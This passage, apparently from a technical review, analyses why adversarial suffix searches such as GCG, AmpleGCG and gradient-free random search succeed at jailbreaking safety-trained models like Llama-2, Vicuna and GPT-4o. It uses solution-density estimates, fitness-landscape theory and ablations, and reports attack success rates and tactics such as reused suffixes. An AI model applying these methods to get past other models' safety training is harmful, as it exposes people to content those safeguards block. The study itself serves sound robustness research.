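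That is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The search lowers the average loss on 20 requests and the evaluation covers 200, so some of the plateau could be ordinary overfitting to the 20. A two-token target is also an unusually weak proxy for compliance, because a model can produce two agreeable tokens and still decline. Neither ablation removes only the extra weight on the opening tokens, so that weight may account for much of the gain over GCG. Whatever the cause, the jump from 20.5% to 96.0% came with the same number of steps and candidates, so some of the apparent shortage of solutions comes from minimizing the wrong loss.

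### Number, density and reachability

A single run can produce thousands of working suffixes, which suggests that many solutions exist. They can still be a tiny share of all candidates, and neither their number nor their share determines how likely a search is to find one.

Suppose that one in 10^50 of the roughly 10^90 possible suffixes works. Then 10^40 suffixes work, but a program that picked suffixes at random would almost certainly never find one. Its chance would be about 3 in 10^45 with the 256,000 tries of a full GCG run, and about 4 in 10^24 with a billion tries per second for the age of the universe.

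If those solutions were scattered at random, they would also be far from any starting point. About 2 × 10^50 suffixes differ from a given one in exactly ten positions, and about two of them would work. Among all the suffixes that differ in nine positions or fewer, the expected number of solutions is less than one in ten thousand. A search would therefore typically have to get ten of the 20 tokens right, and it would have to guess them if the intermediate scores provided no guidance.

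Real solutions are clearly not scattered like that. In the Vicuna runs, 36% of the candidates worked, and each was one token replacement away from the suffix the search held at the time. Working suffixes therefore have many working neighbours, at least among the replacements that GCG's gradient shortlists. Such clusters can be enormous without making solutions common. If every position in one working suffix allowed ten substitutes and all the combinations worked, the cluster would hold about 7 × 10^20 suffixes, which is still only about one in 10^69 of all possible suffixes.

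*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) considers a hypothetical model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit fingerprint that behaves like a random number. Any particular hash has a density of about 2^-256, or one in 10^77, so among 10^90 suffixes, about ten trillion should produce it. Wu and Hilton still consider it computationally infeasible to find even one, because a near miss looks no different from any other wrong answer.

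### Tests with a guaranteed solution

The tests that ARCA and GBDA failed in 2023 show that a solution can exist for a real language model even when a program can't find it. Carlini and colleagues constructed each test backwards to be sure that it had a solution.

Carlini and colleagues took short passages from Wikipedia and placed many token sequences in front of each one. If there were too many possible sequences to try, they drew a million at random. For each sequence, they recorded which token GPT-2 produced after the passage. Some passages nearly always lead to the same token, whatever comes before them. For instance, GPT-2 usually continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if the earlier text opens a square bracket just before the name, the model may close the bracket instead. They chose passages with few possible outputs and made the rarest output the target. The attack then had to find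 any sequence that produced it.

The experiments fixed the prevalence of the target at 10^-6 and gave the attack 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens to adjust, with results averaged over eight sets of tests. Repeat tests gave the attack up to ten times as many adjustable tokens as the known solution used.

| Adjustable tokens, compared with the known solution | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
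| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

A shortage of solutions can't explain these failures. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, and at a density of 10^-6 about 10^41 of them work. Drawing a million sequences at random would turn up at least one solution 63% of the time. ARCA, a directed search, failed on nearly nine tests out of ten. The true densities may be somewhat lower than 10^-6, since the rarest output seen in a sample tends to be a token that turned up by luck. But brute force had found every solution, so each one was within practical reach.

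Carlini and colleagues don't blame the two programs, whose designers mostly wanted to control the text immediately after the adjustable tokens. In these tests, the passage separates those tokens from the text they have to control. The tests show that a search that follows misleading signals can miss solutions even when there are vast numbers of them, dense enough for blind guessing to find. The comparison doesn't include GCG, which appeared a month later.

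Liao and Sun later produced a similar result on a safety-trained model, Llama-2, partly by accident. They ran GCG separately on each of 445 requests and tried every candidate suffix from each run, but none worked for 127 of the requests. They put 56 of those 127 into a test set. One universal suffix, optimised on other requests, worked on 27% of the 56, and a collection of 257 suffixes from the same kind of run worked on 80%. They also trained a language model, AmpleGCG, to write suffixes, using a varied sample drawn from millions of earlier successes. With 1,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on all 56.

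Some of those successes were probably judging errors. But Kumar and colleagues tested their improved generator on the full set of 100 requests that contained the 56, and required two judges to agree. With 400 attempts per request, it found working suffixes for 97, so at least 53 of the 56 requests had one. The direct search had produced about 200,000 candidates per request, and none of them worked. The suffixes that worked came from searches on other requests, so they could be found, but not by lowering the loss of the request in question from that starting point.

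### How many output tokens an input token controls

Another way to test whether solutions exist is to measure how much of the output a few input tokens can control. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) did this with Pythia-70M, a small model without safety training. Each run used a random context of 40 tokens and a random target of one, two or four tokens. The program could replace only the first *a* tokens of the context. It went through those positions once, in order, trying all of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary tokens at each one and keeping the token that lowered the target loss most. A run succeeded if greedy decoding then produced exactly the target.

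Half the runs succeeded with 11.7 adjustable tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for a two-token target and 33.4 for a four-token target. From these three results, Fort estimates that each input token controls about 0.12 output tokens, so forcing one output token takes about eight input tokens.

Most random targets need at least one adjustable token per target token. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*^*a* ways to fill *a* positions, and each leads to one greedy continuation, so at most *V*^*a* continuations are possible. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the target is one token longer than the adjustable part, at least 49,999 out of every 50,000 targets have no solution. One adjustable token per target token would be enough for every target only if every input led to a different output. That doesn't happen in language models, because many different contexts lead to the same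 likely next word, and most random strings almost never come up.

The search also accounts for some of the gap. Fort's program never revisits a position, so a better search might need fewer tokens. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), which applies control theory to prompting, notes more generally that the prompts found in experiments give only a lower bound on the outputs a model can be made to produce.

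Fort ran a similar attack on the model's activations, the lists of numbers its first layer produces for each token. Changing the 512 numbers for one token was enough to control about 24 output tokens, compared with 0.12 per token in the token attack. But those 512 numbers hold 8,192 bits, while a choice among 50,000 tokens holds about 16. Measured in bits, the activation attack needs about 22 bits of input for each bit of output, and the token attack needs about 8. Fort takes this similarity as support for the view that models are easy to attack when the attacker's input space is large compared with the output space. The token evidence is thin because it comes from one small model and one simple search, and the two figures still differ by a factor of 2.6.

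A 20-token suffix holds about 300 bits, which at Fort's measured ratio can control about 36 bits of output, less than three random tokens. An agreeable opening takes far fewer bits than a random string, because the rest of the phrase is likely once the first word or two are in place. Thirty-six bits is enough to make a phrase with a target loss of 25 nearly certain. The ratio was measured on a 70-million-parameter model, so nobody can infer with much confidence that it holds for chat models. If it does, 20 tokens are enough to produce many target phrases of the usual kind, but not long arbitrary strings.

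### What extra solutions are worth to a local search

A search that draws candidates at random would be ten times as fast if there were ten times as many solutions. In *Local Search and the Number of Solutions*, Clark, Frank and colleagues tested how much local search gains from having more solutions. They generated random problems small enough for a systematic program to count every solution, discarded those with none, and timed local search on the rest.

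Some of the problems were SAT formulas, on which they ran GSAT. The others were constraint satisfaction problems, which resemble SAT except that each variable can take several values (ten, in this case) and each constraint forbids certain pairs of values. On these they ran MC-log, a search that picks a variable involved in a violated constraint and usually, but not always, gives it the best available value. They plotted the logarithm of the search effort against the logarithm of the number of solutions and fitted a straight line.

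| Search and problems | Slope | Correlation | Saving from ten times as many solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-log, loose constraints | −0.36 | −0.56 | 2.3-fold |
| MC-log, about half of random problems soluble | −0.61 | −0.70 | 4.1-fold |
| MC-log, tight constraints | −0.29 | −0.28 | 1.9-fold |
| GSAT, about half of random formulas soluble | −0.44 | −0.77 | 2.8-fold |
| Blind sampling, for comparison | −1 | | 10-fold |

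Having more solutions helps local search, but much less than it would help blind sampling. Of two problems with the same small number of solutions, one could take nearly 1,000 times as much search as the other. Problems were hardest around the point where half of the random problems had a solution. When Clark and colleagues tightened the constraints beyond that point, the problems that still had solutions had even fewer of them but were easier to solve. One explanation they suggest is that several solutions can pull a local search in conflicting directions.

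The GSAT formulas also show that a search can succeed even when solutions are very rare. Each formula has 100 variables and 430 clauses of three parts each. A clause rules out one eighth of the assignments, so on average a fraction (7/8)^430 of them, or about one in 10^25, satisfies the whole formula. These solutions are 10^19 times rarer than the targets in Carlini and colleagues' tests. Yet a GSAT try on these formulas lasts 342 flips, so even a formula that GSAT solves on only one try in 100 takes about 34,000 flips. ARCA, by contrast, failed on most tests where a million random guesses would probably have been enough. Unlike the number of violated clauses, the signal that ARCA followed was evidently not a helpful guide to solutions.

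### How far anyone has measured the density

One objection to the claim that working suffixes are plentiful is that hardly anyone has measured their density directly. The obvious method is to draw random inputs and count. Wu and Hilton did this to measure how often each token became the top prediction of language models with one, two and four layers. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight sources, such as Spanish words or hexadecimal characters. The rarest tokens they studied had a density of 10^-9. Counting can't measure densities much lower than that, even on tiny models, and a density of 10^-50 would be infeasible to measure this way.

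Cheaper estimates use importance sampling, which draws from a distribution $q$ that favours promising inputs and then corrects for the bias. If $p$ is the original distribution and $t$ the target token, the density is

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x)=t]\right],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's top token and the last factor is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Suppose a million candidates include ten solutions, and eight of these lie in a region of 1,000. A program that samples only this region succeeds on 0.8% of its draws. Each success gets a weight of one in a thousand, because the region holds that share of all candidates, and the estimate comes to eight in a million. It misses the two solutions outside.

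Wu and Hilton turned GCG's method of proposing replacements into an estimator of this kind. With a budget of 65,536 model runs, far too few to count solutions by random sampling, it and a simpler gradient method beat two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations. But an estimator that relies on search reports a density of zero when it finds no solution, so it can't distinguish a model that has none from one whose solutions are hard to find.

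The latest work, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), still uses small models and single-token targets. They note that searching over inputs often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Their method splits a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. With fifty stages, each passed by one candidate in ten, it could in principle measure a density of 10^-50. However, they apply it to activations rather than text, sampling from a distribution fitted to real activations. The result can be wrong wherever the fit is poor, particularly if the distribution includes activations that no text produces.

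We can't use the success rates of trained generators to estimate what share of all 10^90 possible suffixes work. About 11 of every 200 suffixes that AmpleGCG generated for a request worked on Llama-2, or 7 when two judges had to agree. That is roughly 4 to 6% of the kind of suffixes the generator tends to produce, which might make up almost any share of the 10^90.

There is good evidence that Llama-2 and Vicuna have many working suffixes, both in total and in the region around a successful search, but the overall density of working suffixes is unknown. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that this matters less than it first seems, because local search depends only weakly on density. Not knowing the density matters more for models on which search mostly fails, such as GPT-OSS-20B in Tan and colleagues' tests, because a count of successes doesn't show whether working suffixes are rare or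 GCG just fails to find them.

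## Why a large vocabulary leaves few dead ends

Each extra neighbour gives a search another chance to find an improvement, and suffixes have far more neighbours than logic formulas do. A simple random model shows how much this helps and where it stops helping.

### Counting neighbours and dead ends

A string of $L$ positions with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has $D = L(V-1)$ neighbours, which gives 639,980 for a 20-token suffix on Llama-2 and 20 for a binary string of the same length. There are also far fewer binary strings of that length than suffixes, so binary strings of 300 positions make a fairer comparison. There are about 2 × 10^90 of those, close to the number of suffixes, but each has only 300 neighbours.

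We can isolate the effect of the number of neighbours by assuming that every candidate's score is an independent random draw. Biologists call this uncorrelated landscape the House of Cards model. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) traces the name to John Kingman's idea that any mutation brings down everything evolution has built.

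Take one candidate and its $D$ neighbours. Their scores are $D+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the lowest. The chance that the candidate beats all its neighbours, and so is a local minimum, is therefore

$$\frac{1}{D+1}.$$

Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, give this argument and multiply the result by the number of candidates to get the expected number of local minima.

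| String | Neighbours | Share of candidates that are local minima | Expected number of local minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 positions, 2 symbols | 20 | 1 in 21 | 49,932 |
| 300 positions, 2 symbols | 300 | 1 in 301 | 7 × 10^87 |
| 20 positions, 32,000 tokens | 639,980 | 1 in 639,981 | 2 × 10^84 |
| 20 positions, 128,000 tokens | 2,559,980 | 1 in 2,559,981 | 5 × 10^95 |

The first row agrees with the 49,935 local minima Stadler reported for one random landscape of that size. The second and third rows have nearly the same number of candidates, but the larger vocabulary makes dead ends about 2,100 times rarer.

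The last two columns also settle an old argument in biology. Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, thought that evolving populations would keep getting trapped at the landscapes' many local optima. Ronald Fisher replied that a candidate with many neighbours has to beat all of them to be a local optimum, and very few can. Pahujani and Krug point out that both were right about uncorrelated landscapes, because local optima are a tiny share of the candidates but their number is still astronomical.

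### Why a greedy search still stops early

Although local minima are so rare, steepest descent on an uncorrelated landscape runs into one almost at once. From a random start, the first step nearly always succeeds, and it leads to the best of 640,000 draws. To improve again, the search needs the best of a new set of 640,000 to beat the best of the old set, which happens half the time. A third step requires three such sets to have their lowest scores in descending order, which has a probability of one in six. The average number of steps is therefore

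$$1 + \frac12 + \frac16 + \frac1{24} + \dots = e - 1 \approx 1.72.$$

*Greedy adaptive walks on a correlated fitness landscape* (Park, Neidhart and Krug, 2015) credits this result to the biologist H. Allen Orr, who published it in 2003. The result doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores, but it assumes that each step brings an almost entirely new set of neighbours. In a 20-token suffix, about one neighbour in 20 stays the same after a step, which shortens the walk slightly.

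A search that moves to a randomly chosen better neighbour lasts longer. A candidate's rank is the share of all candidates that score better, so the best has rank 0 and the worst has rank 1. Each random improving step is equally likely to land anywhere between the current rank and 0, which lowers the natural logarithm of the rank by 1 on average. The walk usually ends once the rank is around $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of neighbours, because no neighbour is then likely to be better. Its length therefore grows as $\ln D$. *Length of adaptive walk on uncorrelated and correlated fitness landscapes* (2014) gives an average length of $\ln D + 1.1$ for binary strings, starting from the worst possible candidate. For a 20-token suffix, this formula gives about 14 steps.

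*Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) compares where three kinds of adaptive walk end. On binary strings with $D$ neighbours, greedy walks are the shortest and end at the best scores, with an average rank of about $0.40/D$. Random improving walks end at about $0.62/D$. In simulations, "reluctant" walks, which always take the smallest available improvement, last about $D/2$ steps and end at a rank of about $1/D$, no better than a typical local minimum.

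But when neighbours' scores are unrelated, a greedy walk does no better than guessing. It examines $e \approx 2.7$ neighbourhoods of $D$ candidates on average, including the last, where it finds no improvement. The best of $2.7D$ random candidates has an average rank of about $0.37/D$, as a fraction of all suffixes. For 20-token suffixes, either method finds roughly the best one in 1.6 million, which would be useless if only one in 10^50 worked. A large vocabulary makes local minima rare, but a search can't use this to make progress unless neighbours' scores are related.

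Real landscapes have such relations, and at least one also has far fewer dead ends than the random model. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* covers all 160,000 variants of a protein at four positions, each with 20 possible amino acids. Experiments supplied 93% of the scores, and a statistical model supplied the rest. Each variant has 76 neighbours, so an uncorrelated landscape of that size would have about 2,080 local optima, whereas the protein's landscape had 30.

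Suffix searches also behave differently from searches on an uncorrelated landscape. On such a landscape, 500 batches of equal size would produce a new lowest loss about seven times, and the chance of any new low after step 350 would be 30%. In Xiao's runs on Llama-3, GCG's loss kept falling until step 500.

### Paths that improve at every step

The share of local minima measures how often a search has no improving move, but not how far improving moves can take it. In the 1970s, John Maynard Smith asked a similar question about proteins, which was whether evolution could get from one working protein to a distant one by changing one amino acid at a time, given that most proteins don't work. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (Krug, 2019) gives the answer for working proteins scattered at random. A large connected network of them is likely to exist if each has, on average,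 more than one working neighbour. For suffixes with 640,000 neighbours each, a density of about one working suffix in 640,000 would be enough.

That network lets a search move between candidates that are all good enough. Accessibility percolation concerns a stricter kind of path, on which every step must improve the score. In Krug's review, whether such a path connects two distant candidates on an uncorrelated landscape depends on their difference in rank, $\beta$.

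Consider first the direct paths between two suffixes that differ in all 20 positions. A direct path replaces each token once with its final value, so there are 20! possible orders. Each path has 19 suffixes in between. All their scores must fall between those of the two ends, which has a probability of $\beta^{19}$, and must come in the right order, which has a probability of 1/19!. The expected number of improving direct paths is

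$$20! \times \frac{\beta^{19}}{19!} = 20\,\beta^{19}.$$

If the two ends are half of all ranks apart, this is about 0.00004. The vocabulary has no effect here, because direct paths use only the tokens at the two ends.

Detours change the result. A path can undo a replacement and make it again later, or step sideways by putting in a token that neither end contains. Any particular long path is less likely to improve at every step, but the number of possible paths grows so quickly that it more than makes up for this. Let $a$ be the alphabet size, so $a = V$ for suffixes. When the ends differ in every position, the expected number of improving paths grows or shrinks roughly as the $L$-th power of

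$$\frac{1}{a}\left(e^{(a-1)\beta} - e^{-\beta}\right).$$

If this quantity is below 1, the expected number of paths goes to zero as the strings get longer. If it is above 1, the expected number grows without bound. The threshold is the value of $\beta$ at which the quantity equals 1, which is close to $\ln(a)/a$ for large alphabets.

Schmiegelt and Krug (2019) proved the general result in *Accessibility Percolation on Cartesian Power Graphs* and also calculated the path lengths at the threshold. For large alphabets, each position changes about $\ln(a)$ times. The thresholds in the last two rows below come from the approximation.

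| Alphabet size | Threshold difference in rank | Changes per position | Steps for 20 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.8 | 37 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 63 |
| 32,000 | 0.0003 | 10.4 | 207 |
| 128,000 | 0.00009 | 11.8 | 235 |

With a vocabulary of two symbols, improving paths typically exist only from the worst candidates to the best. With 32,000 tokens, a suffix with a middling score probably has an improving path to almost any distant suffix that ranks above it by more than 0.03% of the full ranking.

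The theorem assumes that the strings are long, every replacement is allowed, and the scores are independent. It fixes the alphabet and lets the length grow without limit, whereas a suffix has few positions and a huge vocabulary. The half of the result about rank differences below the threshold still holds for short strings, because the chance that a path exists can't exceed the expected number of paths. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, a rank difference 10% below the threshold gives an expected number of about 0.0006, so a path is very unlikely. At 10% above, the expected number exceeds 10^14. This doesn't prove that a path is likely, since a few landscapes with enormous numbers of paths could account for the average. Even for long strings, Schmiegelt and Krug prove only that the chance of a path above the threshold stays above zero, though they expect it to approach 1.

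Simulations on short strings support the theory. In *Beyond the Hypercube*, Zagorski, Burda and Waclaw (2016) generated random landscapes and checked whether each had an improving path to the best candidate from the one opposite it, which had a random score. If a path exists exactly when the difference in rank exceeds the threshold, the share of landscapes with a path should be 1 minus the threshold, which is 49%, 69% and 81% for alphabets of 4, 8 and 16 letters. Their estimates, extrapolated to large landscapes, were 47%, 69% and 81%. The strings didn't need to be very long, since with 16 letters even a landscape of 270 million candidates has strings of only seven letters.

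They also confirmed that detours are common on improving paths. On landscapes with a 16-letter alphabet and five-letter strings, 80% of the steps on these paths were sideways, 5% went backwards, and only 15% moved closer to the destination by increasing the number of correct letters.

### When only some replacements are allowed

The second condition is important. Suppose each position can hold A, B or C, and can change only to an adjacent letter. To get from all As to all Cs, every position must pass through B, and the only possible detours are steps back. Schmiegelt and Krug find a threshold of about 1.25 for this case. Two candidates can't differ in rank by more than 1, so on long strings an improving path from all As to all Cs almost never exists, even if all As is the worst candidate and all Cs is the best.

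The three-letter landscape lacks long improving paths because it has too few routes to the same letter, not because its candidates have too few neighbours. A position with an A or a C has one possible change and a position with a B has two, so each candidate has between $L$ and $2L$ neighbours. A binary string has exactly $L$, and its threshold is 0.88. The three-letter landscape also has no larger a share of local minima than the binary one.

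Proteins are an intermediate case. Changing one letter of DNA can turn an amino acid into only some of the other 19. For paths that change aspartic acid to methionine at every position, Schmiegelt and Krug calculate a threshold of 0.46, compared with 0.16 if every change were possible. Ordinary suffix search has no such limits, since any token can replace any other. A search that replaced tokens only with close synonyms would give each suffix fewer neighbours and lose many of the detours.

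The third condition, independent scores, clearly fails for real models. This could make their landscapes easier or harder to cross. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes some smoother landscapes where long improving paths are much more common than on random ones, and others where they almost disappear.

### A path that exists and a path that a search finds

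Even where there are many improving paths, a search can't identify which improving move starts a long one. Krug makes this point about evolving populations, which can't look ahead to choose among the available paths. On an uncorrelated landscape with 32,000 tokens, the improving paths at the threshold have about 200 steps, but a greedy walk stops after fewer than two.

The threshold helps explain the gap. A long improving path needs a difference in rank of at least 0.0003 between its ends. One greedy step brings the search to a rank of about 1/640,000, or 0.0000016. Even the best suffix is then less than 0.0003 better, so a long improving path is unlikely to lead there. A search that tests 512 random neighbours per step and moves only to better ones gets to the same position more slowly, but after about six batches it too is probably past the point where long paths exist.

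Srivastava and colleagues give further reasons to distrust counts of paths. On uncorrelated landscapes with four letters, the average local optimum can be reached by improving paths from about 53% of all candidates. But each search ends at only one of the many optima it could reach, so the share of candidates that can reach an optimum is a poor guide to how often searches end there. They also report a study of partly smooth landscapes in which larger alphabets increased the number of improving paths to the best candidate. The number leading to other optima rose faster, so a smaller share of the paths led to the best one.

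A practical search also tests only a small sample of neighbours. A full GCG run, with its 500 batches of 512, scores only 40% as many candidates as a single suffix has neighbours. If a share $p$ of the neighbours are improvements, a random batch of 512 contains at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{512}.$$

The last column below assumes that the search stays where it is until it finds an improvement.

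| Share of neighbours that improve | Number of improving neighbours | Chance that a batch contains one | Average number of batches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,200 | 92% | 1.1 |
| 0.05% | 320 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 0.005% | 32 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 0.00016% | 1 | 0.08% | 1,250 |

A suffix with 32 improving neighbours is not a local minimum, but a random batch of candidates would contain none of those neighbours 39 times out of 40. GCG changes these odds by using gradients to shortlist candidates. It also accepts worse candidates, so it may leave the suffix before finding any of the improvements.

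How much a large vocabulary helps depends on how many candidates the search can test. In a single batch, only the share of neighbours that are improvements matters, so 0.05% of 640,000 is no easier to hit than 0.05% of 20,000. The larger neighbourhood helps over repeated batches because it is more likely to contain at least one improvement. A binary string of 20 positions has only 20 neighbours, so 20 tests are enough to show that it is a dead end, whereas a failed batch on a suffix leaves more than 639,000 neighbours untested.

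GCG leaves some neighbours untested, which complicates the evidence on how often it gets stuck. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used GCG for a harmless purpose, finding short prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the small model Gemma 2 2B. They ran it several times from the same starting prompts on 50 features, most of them difficult. The gap between the best and worst results from one starting prompt was typically 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. They take this as a sign that GCG tends to fall into local minima.

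But their runs tested only 32 candidates per step. A ten-token prompt for Gemma, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, has some 2.6 million neighbours. Runs with different random batches could end at different levels because they missed different improvements. In another experiment, they revisited prompts along the path of earlier runs and tried tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Some of those tokens also raised the activation, which fits this reading. They don't report what share did, and the batch calculation can't be done without that number.

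Testing every neighbour of a run's final suffix would measure that share directly and show whether the suffix was a local minimum. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this would take as many model evaluations as two and a half GCG runs, or about 25 minutes at the ten minutes per run measured on Llama-2-7B.

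## What the gradient adds

At each step, GCG tests only 512 of a suffix's roughly 640,000 neighbours, drawn from those that rank highly by gradient. Experiments that remove or degrade the gradient suggest that it contributes much less to GCG's success than such a narrow selection might imply.

### The first-order estimate

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B), in a table with one row per vocabulary token. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, but switching from one row to another is not a tiny change. The token can instead be written as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Cardoso and colleagues explain that multiplying this vector by the table gives the same row as looking it up. The multiplication also works with fractional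 entries, so the loss has a derivative with respect to each entry.

Let $a_i$ be the token at position $i$, $e_i$ its one-hot vector and $E_v$ the embedding of token $v$. The estimated change in the loss when $v$ replaces $a_i$ is

$$\hat\Delta_{i,v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{i,v}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{i,a_i}} = (E_v - E_{a_i})^{\top} g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The formula multiplies the distance the embedding moves in each direction by the slope of the loss in that direction, and adds up the results. The replacement with the most negative total looks the most promising. One forward run of the model and one backward run, which computes the derivatives layer by layer, give $g_i$ for every position. The 640,000 estimates then need only multiplications, so together they cost about as much as a few exact losses.

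### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to find character changes that make a classifier assign a news article to the wrong topic. It looks for the changes with the largest predicted increase in the loss on the correct topic. To combine several changes, it recomputes the gradient after each one, adds up the estimates, and keeps the ten versions of the text with the highest totals. Although it doesn't compute the exact loss for each possible change, it got the classifier to choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles, while changing at most a tenth of the characters.

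*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) tests what language models have already learned, such as how to tell whether a film review is favourable. Its program adds a few tokens to the review so that the model fills in a blank with a word that fits the verdict. It chooses these tokens one position at a time, using the gradient estimate to shortlist 10 or 100 candidates, and adds a check by computing the exact score for each. With the tokens it found, RoBERTa classified 91% of reviews correctly, compared with 85% for a prompt written by hand.

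GCG also uses the gradient to shortlist replacements and then computes exact losses, but it covers every position in the suffix. Its shortlists hold 5,120 replacements in total, or 0.8% of all possible single-token replacements, and each step tests a random tenth of them. GCG uses the gradient estimate only to choose the shortlists. It compares the tested replacements, both within and across positions, by their exact losses.

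The optimiser comparison by Zou and colleagues limits how much the gradient can explain. AutoPrompt uses the same gradient estimate as GCG and as many exact evaluations, but did far worse on exact strings. PEZ and GBDA rely more on the gradient, using it to adjust continuous values at every step, and did worse still. On Vicuna, their average losses on the target strings were 2.3 and 2.9, compared with 0.5 for AutoPrompt and 0.1 for GCG.

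### Why the ranking can mislead

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way from one embedding to the next. Suppose that each embedding is a single number $u$ and that the loss is $(u-1)^2$. The current token has $u = 0$, so the loss is 1 and its slope is −2.

| Replacement | Embedding | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
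| B | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 3 | −6 | +3 |

C has the best estimate but makes the loss worse. The predicted change grows in proportion to the distance moved, so tokens far away in the right direction rank highest, even though the linear estimate is least reliable at that distance. A program that relied on the estimate alone would choose C, while one that shortlisted all three and computed their exact losses would choose B.

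Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and the model processes them through many layers, so the loss can bend in more complicated ways. In one example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing one letter to turn "local" into "loral" moved the word's representation inside their classifier close to those of "moral" and "coral", and "local" was no longer among its five nearest words.

### Where the improvements fall

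If the estimate were accurate, improvements would be concentrated at the top of GCG's shortlist. Cardoso and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on their task of activating features inside Gemma 2 2B. A feature is an internal signal that responds to some pattern in the text, such as mentions of magnets. They took prompts saved during earlier GCG runs on 50 features and generated 64 new replacements in GCG's usual way, from a shortlist of the 1,024 best-ranked tokens.

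Replacement tokens near the top of the shortlist were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those near the bottom. But the top ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the estimate was more useful for finding the occasional large improvement than for predicting which tokens would help at all.

The ranking can still be useful, because the shortlist covers only the top 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary, and an even spread of improvements within it doesn't show whether those tokens are better than the rest. To test that, Cardoso and colleagues also generated candidates without the gradient. In one control, they drew tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that point in the prompt. Among these candidates, the best gradient ranks held a larger share of the improvements, the middle ranks were about even, and a second cluster appeared at the very bottom,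 mostly of punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient estimate had therefore ranked some useful tokens among the worst in the vocabulary.

In the other control, they drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and better-ranked tokens again accounted for more of the improvements. This test is cleaner because likely tokens may already cluster at certain ranks. Over the whole vocabulary, the estimate separates better candidates from worse ones to some extent, but its ordering of the best ones is almost useless. So GCG probably loses little by sampling at random from the shortlist.

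The experiment did not involve overcoming refusal, so the pattern may differ for a target loss. Some features respond to a single token, which gives a search little guidance until it tries that token. With a target loss, the gradient might be more informative because an agreeable opening phrase can become gradually more likely.

### Random search

The simplest way to measure what the gradient adds is to run the search without it. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used a random search over 25-token suffixes. Each iteration changes a few adjacent tokens at a random position and keeps the change if it makes a chosen first token of the answer more likely. They combined the search with a long prompt written by hand, and in some runs they started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. The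 table gives the percentage of 50 requests that succeeded, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Hand-written prompt alone | With random search | With random search from a reused suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |

Each run tested one candidate per iteration for at most 10,000 iterations, about 4% of the evaluations in a full GCG run. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to ten restarts but say that one was usually enough. On GPT-4o, whose gradients outsiders can't compute, a customised prompt alone succeeded on 72% of requests. Adding random search and a reused suffix raised this to 100%.

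These results show that search can succeed without gradients, but gradients may still help. The hand-written prompt may have given the search a much easier starting point. It didn't do so for every model. On R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG, the standard prompt succeeded on 8% of requests, and random search with a reused suffix raised this only to 12%. The search also changed several tokens at once and aimed at a single output token, so the small amount of computation it needed can't be compared directly with GCG's.

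*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, January 2026) made a closer comparison, replacing GCG's shortlists with random token swaps and using no hand-written prompt. Like GCG, its basic search computes the exact loss for a batch of candidates and keeps the best. On Llama-2-7B, with 20 tokens and 250,000 evaluations for each method, it succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points). Ben-Tov and Sharif got a similar result for a gradient-free variant in an equal-compute comparison.

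The full version of the method reached 80%. It also uses a loss that penalises the first wrong token more heavily, keeps a history of all the candidates, and tries up to 20 of them on the model. It reached 77% without the new loss and 78% with only one final attempt. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing better among suffixes the search has already generated, and on this model that choice mattered far more than having the gradient. This fits Liao and Sun's finding that GCG throws away many working suffixes.

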